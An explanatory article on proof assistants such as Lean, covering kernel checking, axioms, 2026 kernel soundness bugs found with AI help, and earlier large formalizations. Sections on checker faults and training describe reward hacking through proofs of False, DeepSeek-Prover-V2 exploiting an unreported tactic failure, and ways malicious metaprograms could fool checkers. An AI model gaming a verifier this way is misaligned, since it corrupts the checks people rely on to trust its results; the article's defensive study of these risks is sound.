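# Formal mathematics in proof assistants: what mechanical proof checking settles and what it leaves to people

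## What does a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant is software in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks that every step of a proof follows. The idea dates from the late 1960s. For decades, writing formal proofs remained a specialist activity, because a proof that passes a machine check needs far more detail than one that convinces another mathematician. Artificial-intelligence systems now do much of this work. By the autumn of 2026 they were writing formal proofs millions of lines long, much of which no person had read and only the software had checked.

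Mathematicians ordinarily rely on referees to check proofs, and usually that works. The Indian Express, drawing on Kevin Hartnett's book *The Proof in the Code*, recounts a case where it did not. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer do so.

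Four proof assistants come up most often in this work. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is also a programming language, and most of the recent AI systems write their proofs in it. Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025, grew out of French research in the 1980s and uses a logic closely related to Lean's. Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge in the same decade, works mostly in higher-order logic and has strong automatic proof search. HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote in the 1990s, relies on a few hundred lines of code for the correctness of everything it proves.

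### One theorem, line by line

The sum of two even numbers is even. Trying 4 and 10, then 6 and 8, makes this plausible; a proof covers every pair at once. In Lean it can look like this, in a variant of an example from Lean's own textbook:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
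  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The line that begins with `def` defines `IsEven` as a property of a number n: there exists (∃) some k such that n is twice k. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` for propositions, which are statements one can try to prove. A definition isn't a claim, so it can't be false, but it can fail to capture what its author had in mind. In Mathlib, the community library that most Lean mathematics builds on, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r, as the Zuse Institute Berlin's beginner's guide *tech getting started* (2024) explains. The two definitions are equivalent because 2k = k + k. If the author had let k range over fractions, every whole number would count as even, and the theorem could still be proved.

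The statement comes next. It runs from `theorem` to `:=` and doesn't yet prove anything. It means that for any natural numbers m and n, if m is even (assumption `hm`) and n is even (assumption `hn`), then m + n is even.

The proof is whatever follows `:=`, and `by` means that it consists of tactics, commands that each build part of a formal proof. The first `obtain` uses the assumption that m is even, which means that m is twice some number. It names that number `a` and records the equation m = 2a as `ha`. The second does the same for n, with `b` and `hb`. The claim to be proved has the form "there exists a k", and `refine` supplies a + b as that k. The `?_` marks what still has to be proved, that m + n equals 2(a + b). The last line proves this by replacing m with 2a and n with 2b and multiplying out the right-hand side, which gives 2a + 2b on both sides.

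As someone types a proof, the editor shows the available assumptions and the remaining goal after each line. A program that writes proofs can work from the same display. Rocq's developers describe the procedure as backward reasoning, which starts with the theorem as the goal and transforms it until nothing is left to prove.

A statement can be well formed and false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ once n is 3 or more, with a, b and c ranging over the natural numbers. The line is false because those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement, but a proof of it will never compile.

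### Proofs as expressions with types

Lean checks a proof by checking types, a routine task in programming. A programming language sorts data into types: 7 is a natural number, a word is a string of characters, and a function on numbers cannot be applied to a word. In Lean a proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs. Writing `h : P` asserts that h is a proof of P, just as `7 : Nat` asserts that 7 is a natural number. An implication, P → Q, is the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q, so concluding Q from P and P → Q means applying a function to its argument. This idea is usually called the Curry–Howard correspondence, and Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains it at length. The theorem about even numbers is therefore a function. It takes two numbers and, for each, a pair containing a witness (the number's half) and an equation. It returns a pair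 for their sum, containing the sum of the two halves, a + b, as the witness and a new equation. Checking the theorem means confirming that the output has the type `IsEven (m + n)` for any numbers m and n.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so later theorems can use a result but not how someone proved it. A clumsy proof found by a machine therefore supports later theorems in Lean as well as an elegant one does.

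Few people write long proofs directly as functions. They use tactics, each of which writes a piece of the function. One tactic solves systems of linear inequalities, and another searches the library for a theorem that finishes the goal. When ZIB used that search to prove that the sum of two even integers is even, it produced a one-line proof that is considerably harder to read than the long one. Tactics can be intricate, and anybody can write new ones, so some will contain mistakes. These mistakes do not reach the theorems, because every finished expression goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a manual for people who want to write a kernel, describes it as the minimum of machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel computes the type of each part of the expression, confirms that every function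 receives an argument of the type it expects, and unfolds definitions such as `IsEven` where it must. At the end, it compares the resulting type with the statement. According to Lean's developers, the worst a faulty tactic can do is produce a confusing error message.

### Axioms, and the word "sorry"

Justifications end at axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three, which Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains. Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other. The quotient axiom lets a mathematician treat related objects as the same, so 3 and 10 become one element if only the remainder on division by 7 matters. The axiom of choice gives a particular member of any collection known to have one, without giving a way to find it. Together, the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition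 either holds or does not. Most mathematicians use all of these principles daily without mentioning them.

Anyone can declare further axioms, and the software cannot determine whether they are consistent. Lean's *Axioms* shows the danger with two lines of code that declare falsehood as an axiom and derive 2 = 5 from it. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, including those that enter through other theorems. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms. An entry named `Lean.trustCompiler`, for instance, means that compiled code performed a calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it.

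The most common unwelcome entry is `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything. An author who has a statement but no proof can write `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean issues a warning and continues. This lets people lay out a long plan of statements before they have proved any of them. It also makes conjectures easy to write down. The programming guide Learn X in Y Minutes includes the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The guide states the conjecture in a few lines, gives `sorry` as the proof, and leaves the real proof as an exercise. Lean's editor marks a proved theorem with blue ticks, even when the theorem depends on an earlier result that uses `sorry`. This is one reason Lean's developers advise readers to print the axioms as well.

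### In what sense the verifier is perfect

Researchers who train theorem-proving programs often call a proof assistant a perfect verifier. This is accurate once the formal statement, the definitions it uses and the list of permitted axioms are fixed. The kernel then accepts a candidate proof only if it is a valid proof of that statement from those axioms, whether it came from a professor, a search program or a language model. The check requires no human judgment, and two people who run it on the same file with the same version of Lean get the same answer.

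This describes a kernel that implements its logic correctly, but real kernels are programs and can have soundness bugs, which let them accept a proof of something false. De Moura published a post-mortem of one such bug in Lean in August 2026. Independent checkers reduce the risk. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents one that can verify all of Mathlib and is only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel.

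Acceptance by the kernel establishes a theorem, relative to the axioms, but rejection shows only that this candidate proof failed. The kernel rejects a sound argument with one careless gap just as it rejects nonsense. If nobody offers a proof, the kernel has nothing to check, and no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. A program can list candidate proofs and check each one, but if no proof exists, the search never ends.

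When a proof exists, finding it is far harder than checking it. A checker follows a fixed text in which each step depends on a few earlier ones, while whoever searches must choose at every line among tactics and thousands of library theorems. With only ten sensible options per line, there are 10²⁰ candidate proofs of twenty lines. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years. Checking a very long proof can still take a lot of computing power. After Anthropic's model Claude had formalized a proof of that theorem, the company asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code, and his own computer ran out of memory trying to compile them. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. He reports on Xena that he managed this on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

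The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. Lean's developers separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and even their strictest checking procedure relies on a person having written the right statement. The kernel's acceptance doesn't show that a theorem is worth having, either. For example, Lean's library sets division by zero equal to zero, which spares authors many side conditions but also makes 1/0 = 0 a theorem. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that "junk" theorems like this are a reason not to read mathematical significance into a passed check.

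### Essays, software tests and training

Marking an essay is quite different from checking a proof with a kernel. Two competent examiners can disagree without either making a mistake, and fluent writing can earn marks for a weak argument, whereas style has no effect on whether a kernel accepts a proof.

Software tests are a closer comparison, since they too run without a judge. But a test suite tries a program only on chosen inputs. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so forty tests would support the claim that it always does, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A program can also pass its tests by recognising the test inputs. A formal proof leaves no untested cases of this kind. The theorem about even numbers covers infinitely many pairs, and the kernel's acceptance holds for all of them. But someone must first write down, in a formal language,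 exactly what is to be shown. This is easier in mathematics than in almost any other subject. Nobody knows how to do it for a good essay, and it hasn't been tried for most commercial software.

These properties suit reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding its successful attempts. A learner may make millions of attempts, too many for people to mark. A second AI model can mark them instead, but it will have blind spots, and the learner tends to get better at exploiting them. A kernel needs little computation to mark an attempt, giving one if it accepts the proof and zero if it does not. Soundness bugs aside, the learner can earn a one only by proving the statement. In an endorsement on Lean's home page, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind names the software's verification capabilities among the keys to building AlphaProof, the company's reinforcement-learning system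 for formal mathematics. An endorsement is weak evidence, though the reasoning behind this one is easy to follow.

The signal is sparse. A proof that fails only in its last line scores zero, just as gibberish does, and a system that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Trainers therefore need many formal statements, including enough easy ones for a system to prove early in training. The statements must also be correct, because a system gets the same reward for proving an easy misstatement as for proving the theorem its author meant to write.

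## Can the checker itself be wrong?

Yes, the checker can be wrong. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in the kernel, and AI models helped find at least four of them. One such bug is enough to undo everything a checker guarantees. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which by definition has no proof, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in one more line and its negation in another. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to prove `False`.

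### Why the kernel is small

Large programs contain mistakes, and the designers of proof assistants have long tried to make most of those mistakes harmless. In the 1970s the British computer scientist Robin Milner did this in a system called LCF by making "theorem" a protected data type. Only functions that carry out a single step of the logic can create a theorem. Every tactic has to call these functions to produce a theorem, so a mistake in a tactic is as harmless as it is in Lean. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design.

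Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began the Automath project in the late 1960s, wanted a system to write out each complete proof in a form that a short, separate program could check. Researchers call this requirement the de Bruijn criterion, and Lean and Rocq both meet it. Someone who doubts Lean's kernel can write another one and run it on the same proof. Checking a proof independently takes extra work with a system in Milner's style, which normally keeps the theorem and discards the proof steps.

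People have to get the trusted part right, which is easier if it is short. Lean's kernel does much more than HOL Light's, which is a few hundred lines long. It handles inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. From each list, the kernel generates the matching rule for proofs by induction. It also handles nested inductive types, such as a tree in which every node carries a list of smaller trees. In Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler ingredients, and the kernel checks each step. After one of the July bugs, Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic. He said he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

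### What lies outside the kernel

A Lean file can contain programs, called metaprograms, that run while Lean reads it. Mathematicians rely on them for new notation and tactics, but they also let an author change what a line beginning with `theorem` does, or run code on the reader's computer as soon as the file loads. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong essay signed Max and Thomas, describes the possibilities. For example, a malicious file could replace Lean's parser or alter the copy of Lean on the reader's disk. Lean's developers already consider it unsafe to run a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, because it can get a false theorem past Lean even if the kernel has no bugs.

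A proof that takes the result of compiled code as an axiom depends on Lean's compiler and on every piece of fast compiled code that replaces a slower definition in the library. The editor's display, including its blue ticks, is also outside the kernel.

The kernel is also a C++ program. It depends on a compiler, Lean's memory management, the GMP library for large-number arithmetic, and the hardware. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that uses the physics of a memory chip to corrupt what it stores.

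To deal with metaprograms, Lean users check a proof without running its author's code next to the kernel. Lean can export a proof as a plain file of definitions, statements and proof expressions, with no executable code. The user gives the comparator a trusted file with the statement to be proved, a list of permitted axioms, and an untrusted file with the proof. The comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and takes out only the export. It then checks that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that a fresh kernel accepts the proof.

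Such a tool becomes part of what people trust. Jason Rute (2025) argued for one on the Lean community's chat server. He wrote that if it ever wrongly reported a statement as proved, the developers should treat the failure like a kernel bug, even if the faulty code was outside the kernel.

### The faults of 2026

In March, Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. This was evidence in Lean's favor at the time, but it showed only that one model, with the help it had, failed to find such a proof. Newer models did better a few months later.

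Patrick Hulin found the first of Lean's two July bugs, issue 14484 on its public tracker, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel omitted a check on one kind of definition, so a malicious metaprogram could prove `False`. According to Lean's release notes, the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where more direct ways to cheat already existed. People who used the comparator were safe, and Lean released a fixed version on 22 July.

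Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. The disproof proved nothing about the conjecture, because it exploited a missing check in how the official kernel handled nested inductive types. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, reproduces long extracts from de Moura's account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a repaired version the same day.

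This bug was worse than Hulin's because it survived the export. An ordinary Lean file couldn't trigger it, since Lean's other checks catch the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Only a metaprogram could bypass those checks. But once the definition was in the exported file, the comparator's fresh kernel made the same mistake. Lean's release notes confirm that the bug worked against the comparator.

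Nanoda made the check that the official kernel omitted, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file exploited both that bug and the official kernel's. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix existed a week before Gopinathan's report. Carneiro's lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, thought that the models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

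The 10 August release of Lean contained a dozen kernel fixes. In the release notes, the developers say that five of them fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and that a sixth may do so. Two of the five bugs left people vulnerable if they relied on the comparator with only the official kernel.

An update on 21 August repaired faults that OpenAI's internal models had helped to find. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported that Lean's kernel could give different results for the same comparison, depending on what it had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent then used this to produce two different proofs of `False`. Lean's release notes record that Nanoda rejected both, as did lean-inductive-models, a tool by Breitner that translates inductive types into simpler ones before checking them. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists Lean4lean as also rejecting the published test case,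 and lists Lean 4.28.0, from months earlier, among the affected versions.

The same update fixed an error in how the kernel decided whether an expression was a proposition. Selsam submitted another false proof, also produced by OpenAI's models, that exploited this error. This time both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug.

Lean's developers also dealt with two weaknesses underneath the kernel. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, one of Lean's internal counters could overflow and corrupt the memory, and an attacker could have used this to produce a proof of `False`. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. Lean's portable Linux releases had also included an old version of GMP with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer GMP, and its kernel refuses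 numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit. Lean's release notes of 14 September list three kernel soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found, which probably include the August ones.

A fault that came to light in September lay outside the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean's editor displaying blue ticks beside a very short proof of the theorem. For one low-level operation on text, Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results, and a proof that used both could derive a contradiction. The company's researchers found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the more dangerous half about 90 minutes after their report, and it was in place after roughly three hours. The rest took five days. Exposing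 the invalid proof did not require a second checker, because `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, which asserts that the compiled result is correct.

### Faults found in training

If a system in training found a way to prove `False`, it would earn full reward for every statement in its training set, including the false ones, and would soon use that method almost exclusively. Researchers call this reward hacking.

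Nobody has publicly established that a system in training found a bug in Lean's kernel. Max thinks this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff searched for all the bugs they reported or came across some through reward hacking. The clearest earlier case involved the software around the kernel. In 2025, Lean users noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had "solved" some problems with a tactic whose failure an old version of Lean did not report. SafeVerify, a tool that compares submitted proofs with a specification, guards against buggy tactics, extra axioms and tampering by metaprograms. Its developers maintain a version that can recheck DeepSeek's solutions.

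Laboratories can reduce the risk by grading proofs with a comparator and more than one kernel, though this takes more computing time. A model that learned to get past these checks too would be harder to notice, and Max and Thomas worry that it would also be good at deceiving people.

### When a second checker helps

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs. If a second checker is equally fallible and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will accept only about one in a million. If the second checker's author copied the faulty code from the first, the second check adds nothing. The July and August cases include both situations and some in between. Nanoda caught the comparison bug because its code differed, while Lean4lean missed the Collatz bug because its code was a port. Nanoda and the official kernel had the same error in the proposition test.

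The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that invalid proofs arrive at random. Someone who wants to deceive two checkers can look for a separate bug in each and exploit both in one file, as Kumar's disproof did. Using independent checkers still helps, because the attacker needs a working bug in each at the same time. By the time of Gopinathan's report, the current version of nanoda rejected the disproof. De Moura concluded that people who rely on a second kernel have to keep both up to date.

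Lean makes it harder to write an independent checker. Thomas, who writes metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, complains that its type theory is in effect "whatever the kernel accepts". Anyone who writes a new checker will tend to consult the official code where the description is incomplete, and may copy its mistakes.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on a common set of proofs, gives some idea of how often checkers make the same mistake. In February Breitner (2026) counted five checkers there, three of them complete. By late November there were 36 entries, though some are variants of others, and the set included 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one of these. Six accepted the same invalid proof, and judging by their names, those six come from four separate projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote all of one of the six, vow-lean-kernel,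 according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*. As AI models write more of the checkers, they may well make the same mistakes in several of them.

The established checkers did better. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't cause it to accept invalid proofs. Rejecting all 97 is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because many of the invalid proofs were included to exploit bugs that had already been found and fixed.

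### Whether people would notice

Max and Thomas have bet 256 dollars on whether people will quickly catch flaws that the checkers miss. Max wins if, within a year of the essay, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes the comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it but take 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw could be a bug or a badly chosen formal statement.

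Max argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to train on Lean, that reinforcement learning regularly produces systems that cheat, and that the cheating will become more skilful. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is relying on detection. Code that interferes with Lean has to call a limited number of conspicuous functions, which a text search can often find. The exported file can't run anything, so people can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine each definition from several angles. This would have exposed the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof, because Lean reports an error when someone writes that definition out as ordinary source code.

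Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, now that models can write a hundred million lines. The Collatz case is little evidence about that risk, because everyone had reason to suspect a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture, and according to the essay, anyone who reviewed it, Claude included, could find the cheat. Mathematicians are less likely to be suspicious when a machine proves something they already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

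### Proving the checker correct

Proving that a checker has no soundness bugs would be better. Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean in Lean partly so that people could prove theorems about its code. That project is unfinished, and nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the last parts to be formalized. Kumar has a stake in this approach because his company uses Candle, a verified checker he co-wrote for a different logic.

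Two newer checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, each have a formal proof of soundness relative to set theory, meaning that they can't accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. Con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust. In the Arena's November results, neither gave a wrong verdict, although each declined to judge nine of the 247 tests that have a right answer. Con-leche checked all of Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time and con-ron in under ten, compared with 34 for the official kernel. Such a soundness proof rules out the kind of missing check that caused the July bugs. The guarantee still depends on the compiler and hardware working correctly, and on someone having correctly stated what "sound" means.

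Even a flawless checker depends on the logic it implements. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. A proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency, with no further assumptions, would therefore show that Lean is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the false one that it is consistent.

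Logicians can compare one system with another. They have shown that Lean's logic, with its three standard axioms, is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent together with certain additional axioms. These assert that, for any finite number n, there are at least n "inaccessible" sets, which are too large to construct from smaller ones by the usual operations. Set theorists regard this as a modest addition. The faults of 2026 were all mistakes in programs, and none called this logic into question. But the comparison leaves open whether set theory itself is consistent. The main reason mathematicians believe it is consistent is that nobody has derived a contradiction from its axioms in about a century of use.

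## How much human work did computer-checked proofs take before AI wrote them?

The best-known formal proofs from before AI systems could write them each took five to eleven years. People wrote every definition, statement and proof script by hand. Only the checking was automatic, as Mahboubi (2016) points out in *Machine-checked mathematics*, drawing on her work on one of these projects.

Two of the three theorems below already had computer-assisted proofs, in which a written argument relies on the output of a program. A reader can follow the argument but has to trust that the program is correct and calculates what the argument requires. In a formal proof, the proof assistant checks the calculations as well as the argument.

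### The four color theorem

By the four color theorem, any flat map whose countries are each in one piece can be colored with four colors so that countries sharing a border get different colors. Countries that touch only at a corner can have the same color. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* dates the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colors were enough for the counties of England.

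Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879. It was wrong, but later proofs follow its outline, which Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*. Suppose some maps need five colors, and take one with the fewest regions. We can assume that exactly three borders meet at every corner. Euler's formula then gives the average number of sides per region as 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of regions, so some region has five sides or fewer. If it has three, erasing one of them gives a smaller map, which needs at most four colors. The region's three neighbors use at most three of these, which leaves one for the region when its border is restored. This contradicts the assumption that the map needs five colors.

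For regions with four or five sides, Kempe freed a color by swapping two colors along a chain of regions. With five sides he sometimes needed two swaps, and the first could disrupt the second. Mathematicians took ten years to notice this error and almost a century to repair the proof.

The repaired proof uses groups of several regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set whose configurations are all reducible proves the theorem.

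Showing that a configuration is reducible means going through the ways to color the ring of regions around it, about 20 million cases for a ring of 14. Mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable by discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch published in 1969, which moves fractions of a side between regions. Under one rule, any region with more than five sides gives a fifth of a side to each five-sided neighbor, so a pentagon with no pentagons next to it ends up with 5 + 5 × 1/5 = 6. The total doesn't change, so the average stays below six and some region must end up below six. Such a region has pentagons around it, and listing its possible surroundings should turn up a reducible configuration in every case.

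Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed such a proof in 1976. They adjusted the discharging rules by trial and error until no configuration had a ring larger than 14, the largest their computers could handle. Their programs then checked reducibility, which took a billion cases according to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*. Appel and Haken checked unavoidability by hand, in about 10,000 cases, and readers later found several small errors in that part. The hand-checked part filled 400 pages of microfiche, according to The Aperiodical's *just how big is a big proof* (2016).

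Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four color theorem in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Their C programs checked that each configuration was reducible and that the set was unavoidable. People still had to check the written argument and confirm that the programs did what the argument claimed. Robertson and his colleagues kept the programs simple to make that easier.

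Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, removed both of those tasks. He began in 2000 with one of the 1997 programs, as a speed test for Rocq, then called Coq. After proving the program correct, he wondered whether he had stated its correctness properly, and concluded that the only way to be sure was to formalize the whole theorem. He finished in 2005, working largely alone, with Benjamin Werner contributing to the reducibility part. A skeptical reader needs to study only about 140 lines, which define maps and the real numbers. Gonthier wrote that people could read the other 60,000 or so "for insight or even entertainment".

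Coq's logic includes a small programming language, so Gonthier could write the reducibility check inside Coq and prove that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. This turned a case analysis with 20 million branches into a two-step proof, although Coq needed an hour to run the calculation. Gonthier reports that the reducibility part took a few months of part-time work, while proving the facts about maps that most readers would accept from a picture took a few years.

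### The Kepler conjecture

Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent. Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. The *Annals* referees couldn't fully certify it, although the many claims they checked in detail all turned out to be essentially correct, and it did not appear in full until 2006. Hales had already announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, in January 2003. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the result.

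The proof first reduces the infinite arrangement to a few balls close to a central one. It then shows, using three large calculations, that no such cluster can be a counterexample.

Flyspeck's longest calculation proves hundreds of inequalities in up to six variables. It uses interval arithmetic, which replaces a number by a range certain to contain it. For example, suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive whenever x lies between 1 and 2. Subtracting the range of arctan x from the range of x gives −0.11 to 1.22, which includes negative numbers and so doesn't prove the claim. A sharper method that also uses the function's derivatives gives 0.108 to 0.927, which proves it. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 cases. HOL Light proves every arithmetic result as a theorem, so the computation, run in July and August 2014, took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second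 run that October gave identical results.

Another calculation lists the possible shapes of a counterexample. Each cluster corresponds to a network of points and lines that obeys strict conditions, and there are 18,762 such networks. The original proof used a Java program to find them. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the program in Isabelle's logic and proved that the new version missed none.

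The last calculation rules these networks out. Each one gives a system of inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy, and the computer simplifies the system until only linear inequalities remain. Suppose a system contains x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with y gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and, since x is at least 2, y ≥ 4. These can't all be true. Flyspeck checked 43,078 linear systems in about 15 hours.

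The written part of the proof needed the most human work. Hales wrote a new version for the team to formalize in place of the 2006 text. This version, a book, served as the blueprint, or detailed plan, and he revised it as the formalization turned up problems. An unpublished 84-page appendix adds detail, including the full proof of an inequality that the book had left to a computer calculation.

The paper has 22 authors but gives neither a line count nor an estimate of person-years. It describes Flyspeck as roughly similar in size and complexity to the odd order project and to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years, including the work of designing and writing the kernel. By that comparison, Flyspeck probably took tens of person-years, but this is a rough guess.

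Flyspeck's proof is split between two proof assistants: the list of networks is in Isabelle and the rest is in HOL Light. The statement that connects the two parts had to be translated by hand, and Hales and colleagues call this the project's greatest vulnerability to error.

### The odd order theorem

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. A finite group is solvable if it breaks down into cyclic groups of prime size. Their proof filled a whole issue of a journal. It used no computer calculation, so formalizing it tested whether a proof assistant could handle a long argument that draws on many areas of algebra.

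Gonthier led the project to check the odd order theorem in Coq, which took six years. He told Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, that when he first presented the plan, his team thought he had "delusions of grandeur". They finished on 20 September 2012. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, count more than 150,000 lines, with roughly 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. The team worked from two later books that simplify the original argument.

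The table takes its figures from the projects' own papers, with page counts from the published proofs.

| Theorem | People | Years | Lines of formal proof | Length of the informal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four color | Gonthier, with Werner on one part | 2000–2005 | about 60,000 | 139 pages (1977), 43 pages (1997), plus programs |
| Odd order | 15 authors | six years, to 2012 | more than 150,000 | 255 pages (1963), about 250 in the later books |
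| Kepler | 22 authors | 2003–2014 | no total in the paper | 269 pages (2006), plus programs |

### What the work consisted of

Part of the work was filling in details that mathematicians leave out. Mahboubi gives as an example the usual formula for the determinant of a matrix, a sum of signed products of its entries. A trained reader knows where the index starts and stops, that the sum and products use the arithmetic of the entries, and that the sign has to be converted into the same kind of number. Coq needs these details even though the formula omits them. Writing them out every time would have made the proof unreadable, so the team programmed Coq to infer them.

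Much more of the work went into building theory that the proof assistant lacked. In the odd order project, almost 80 per cent of the code covers preliminaries such as linear algebra, Galois theory and the algebraic numbers. Gonthier and colleagues say that getting these libraries right took more time than anything else, because they had to reorganize them repeatedly as new material arrived. Flyspeck expanded HOL Light's library of geometry and measure theory. For the four color theorem, Gonthier replaced drawings of maps with hypermaps, finite sets of points with three functions that record which point comes next around a region, a corner or an edge. In the process he found a hypermap version, new as far as he knew, of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop has an inside and an outside.

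The source texts also needed repair. The odd order team corrected or rephrased a few arguments. Flyspeck corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text, and Hales and colleagues published a correction. Bauer and Nipkow's work also exposed a bug in the old Java program, which had not affected the 1998 proof but caused an early draft of the new one to miss two networks. None of these errors overturned a theorem. Since Flyspeck formalized the rewritten proof, the Flyspeck team doesn't claim to have shown that the original was free of errors.

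### Formal and informal length

Researchers often compare the length of a formal proof with that of the text it formalizes, a ratio known as the de Bruijn factor. In the odd order project, about 250 pages became about 40,000 lines, not counting the preliminary libraries:

40,000 ÷ 250 = 160 formal lines per page.

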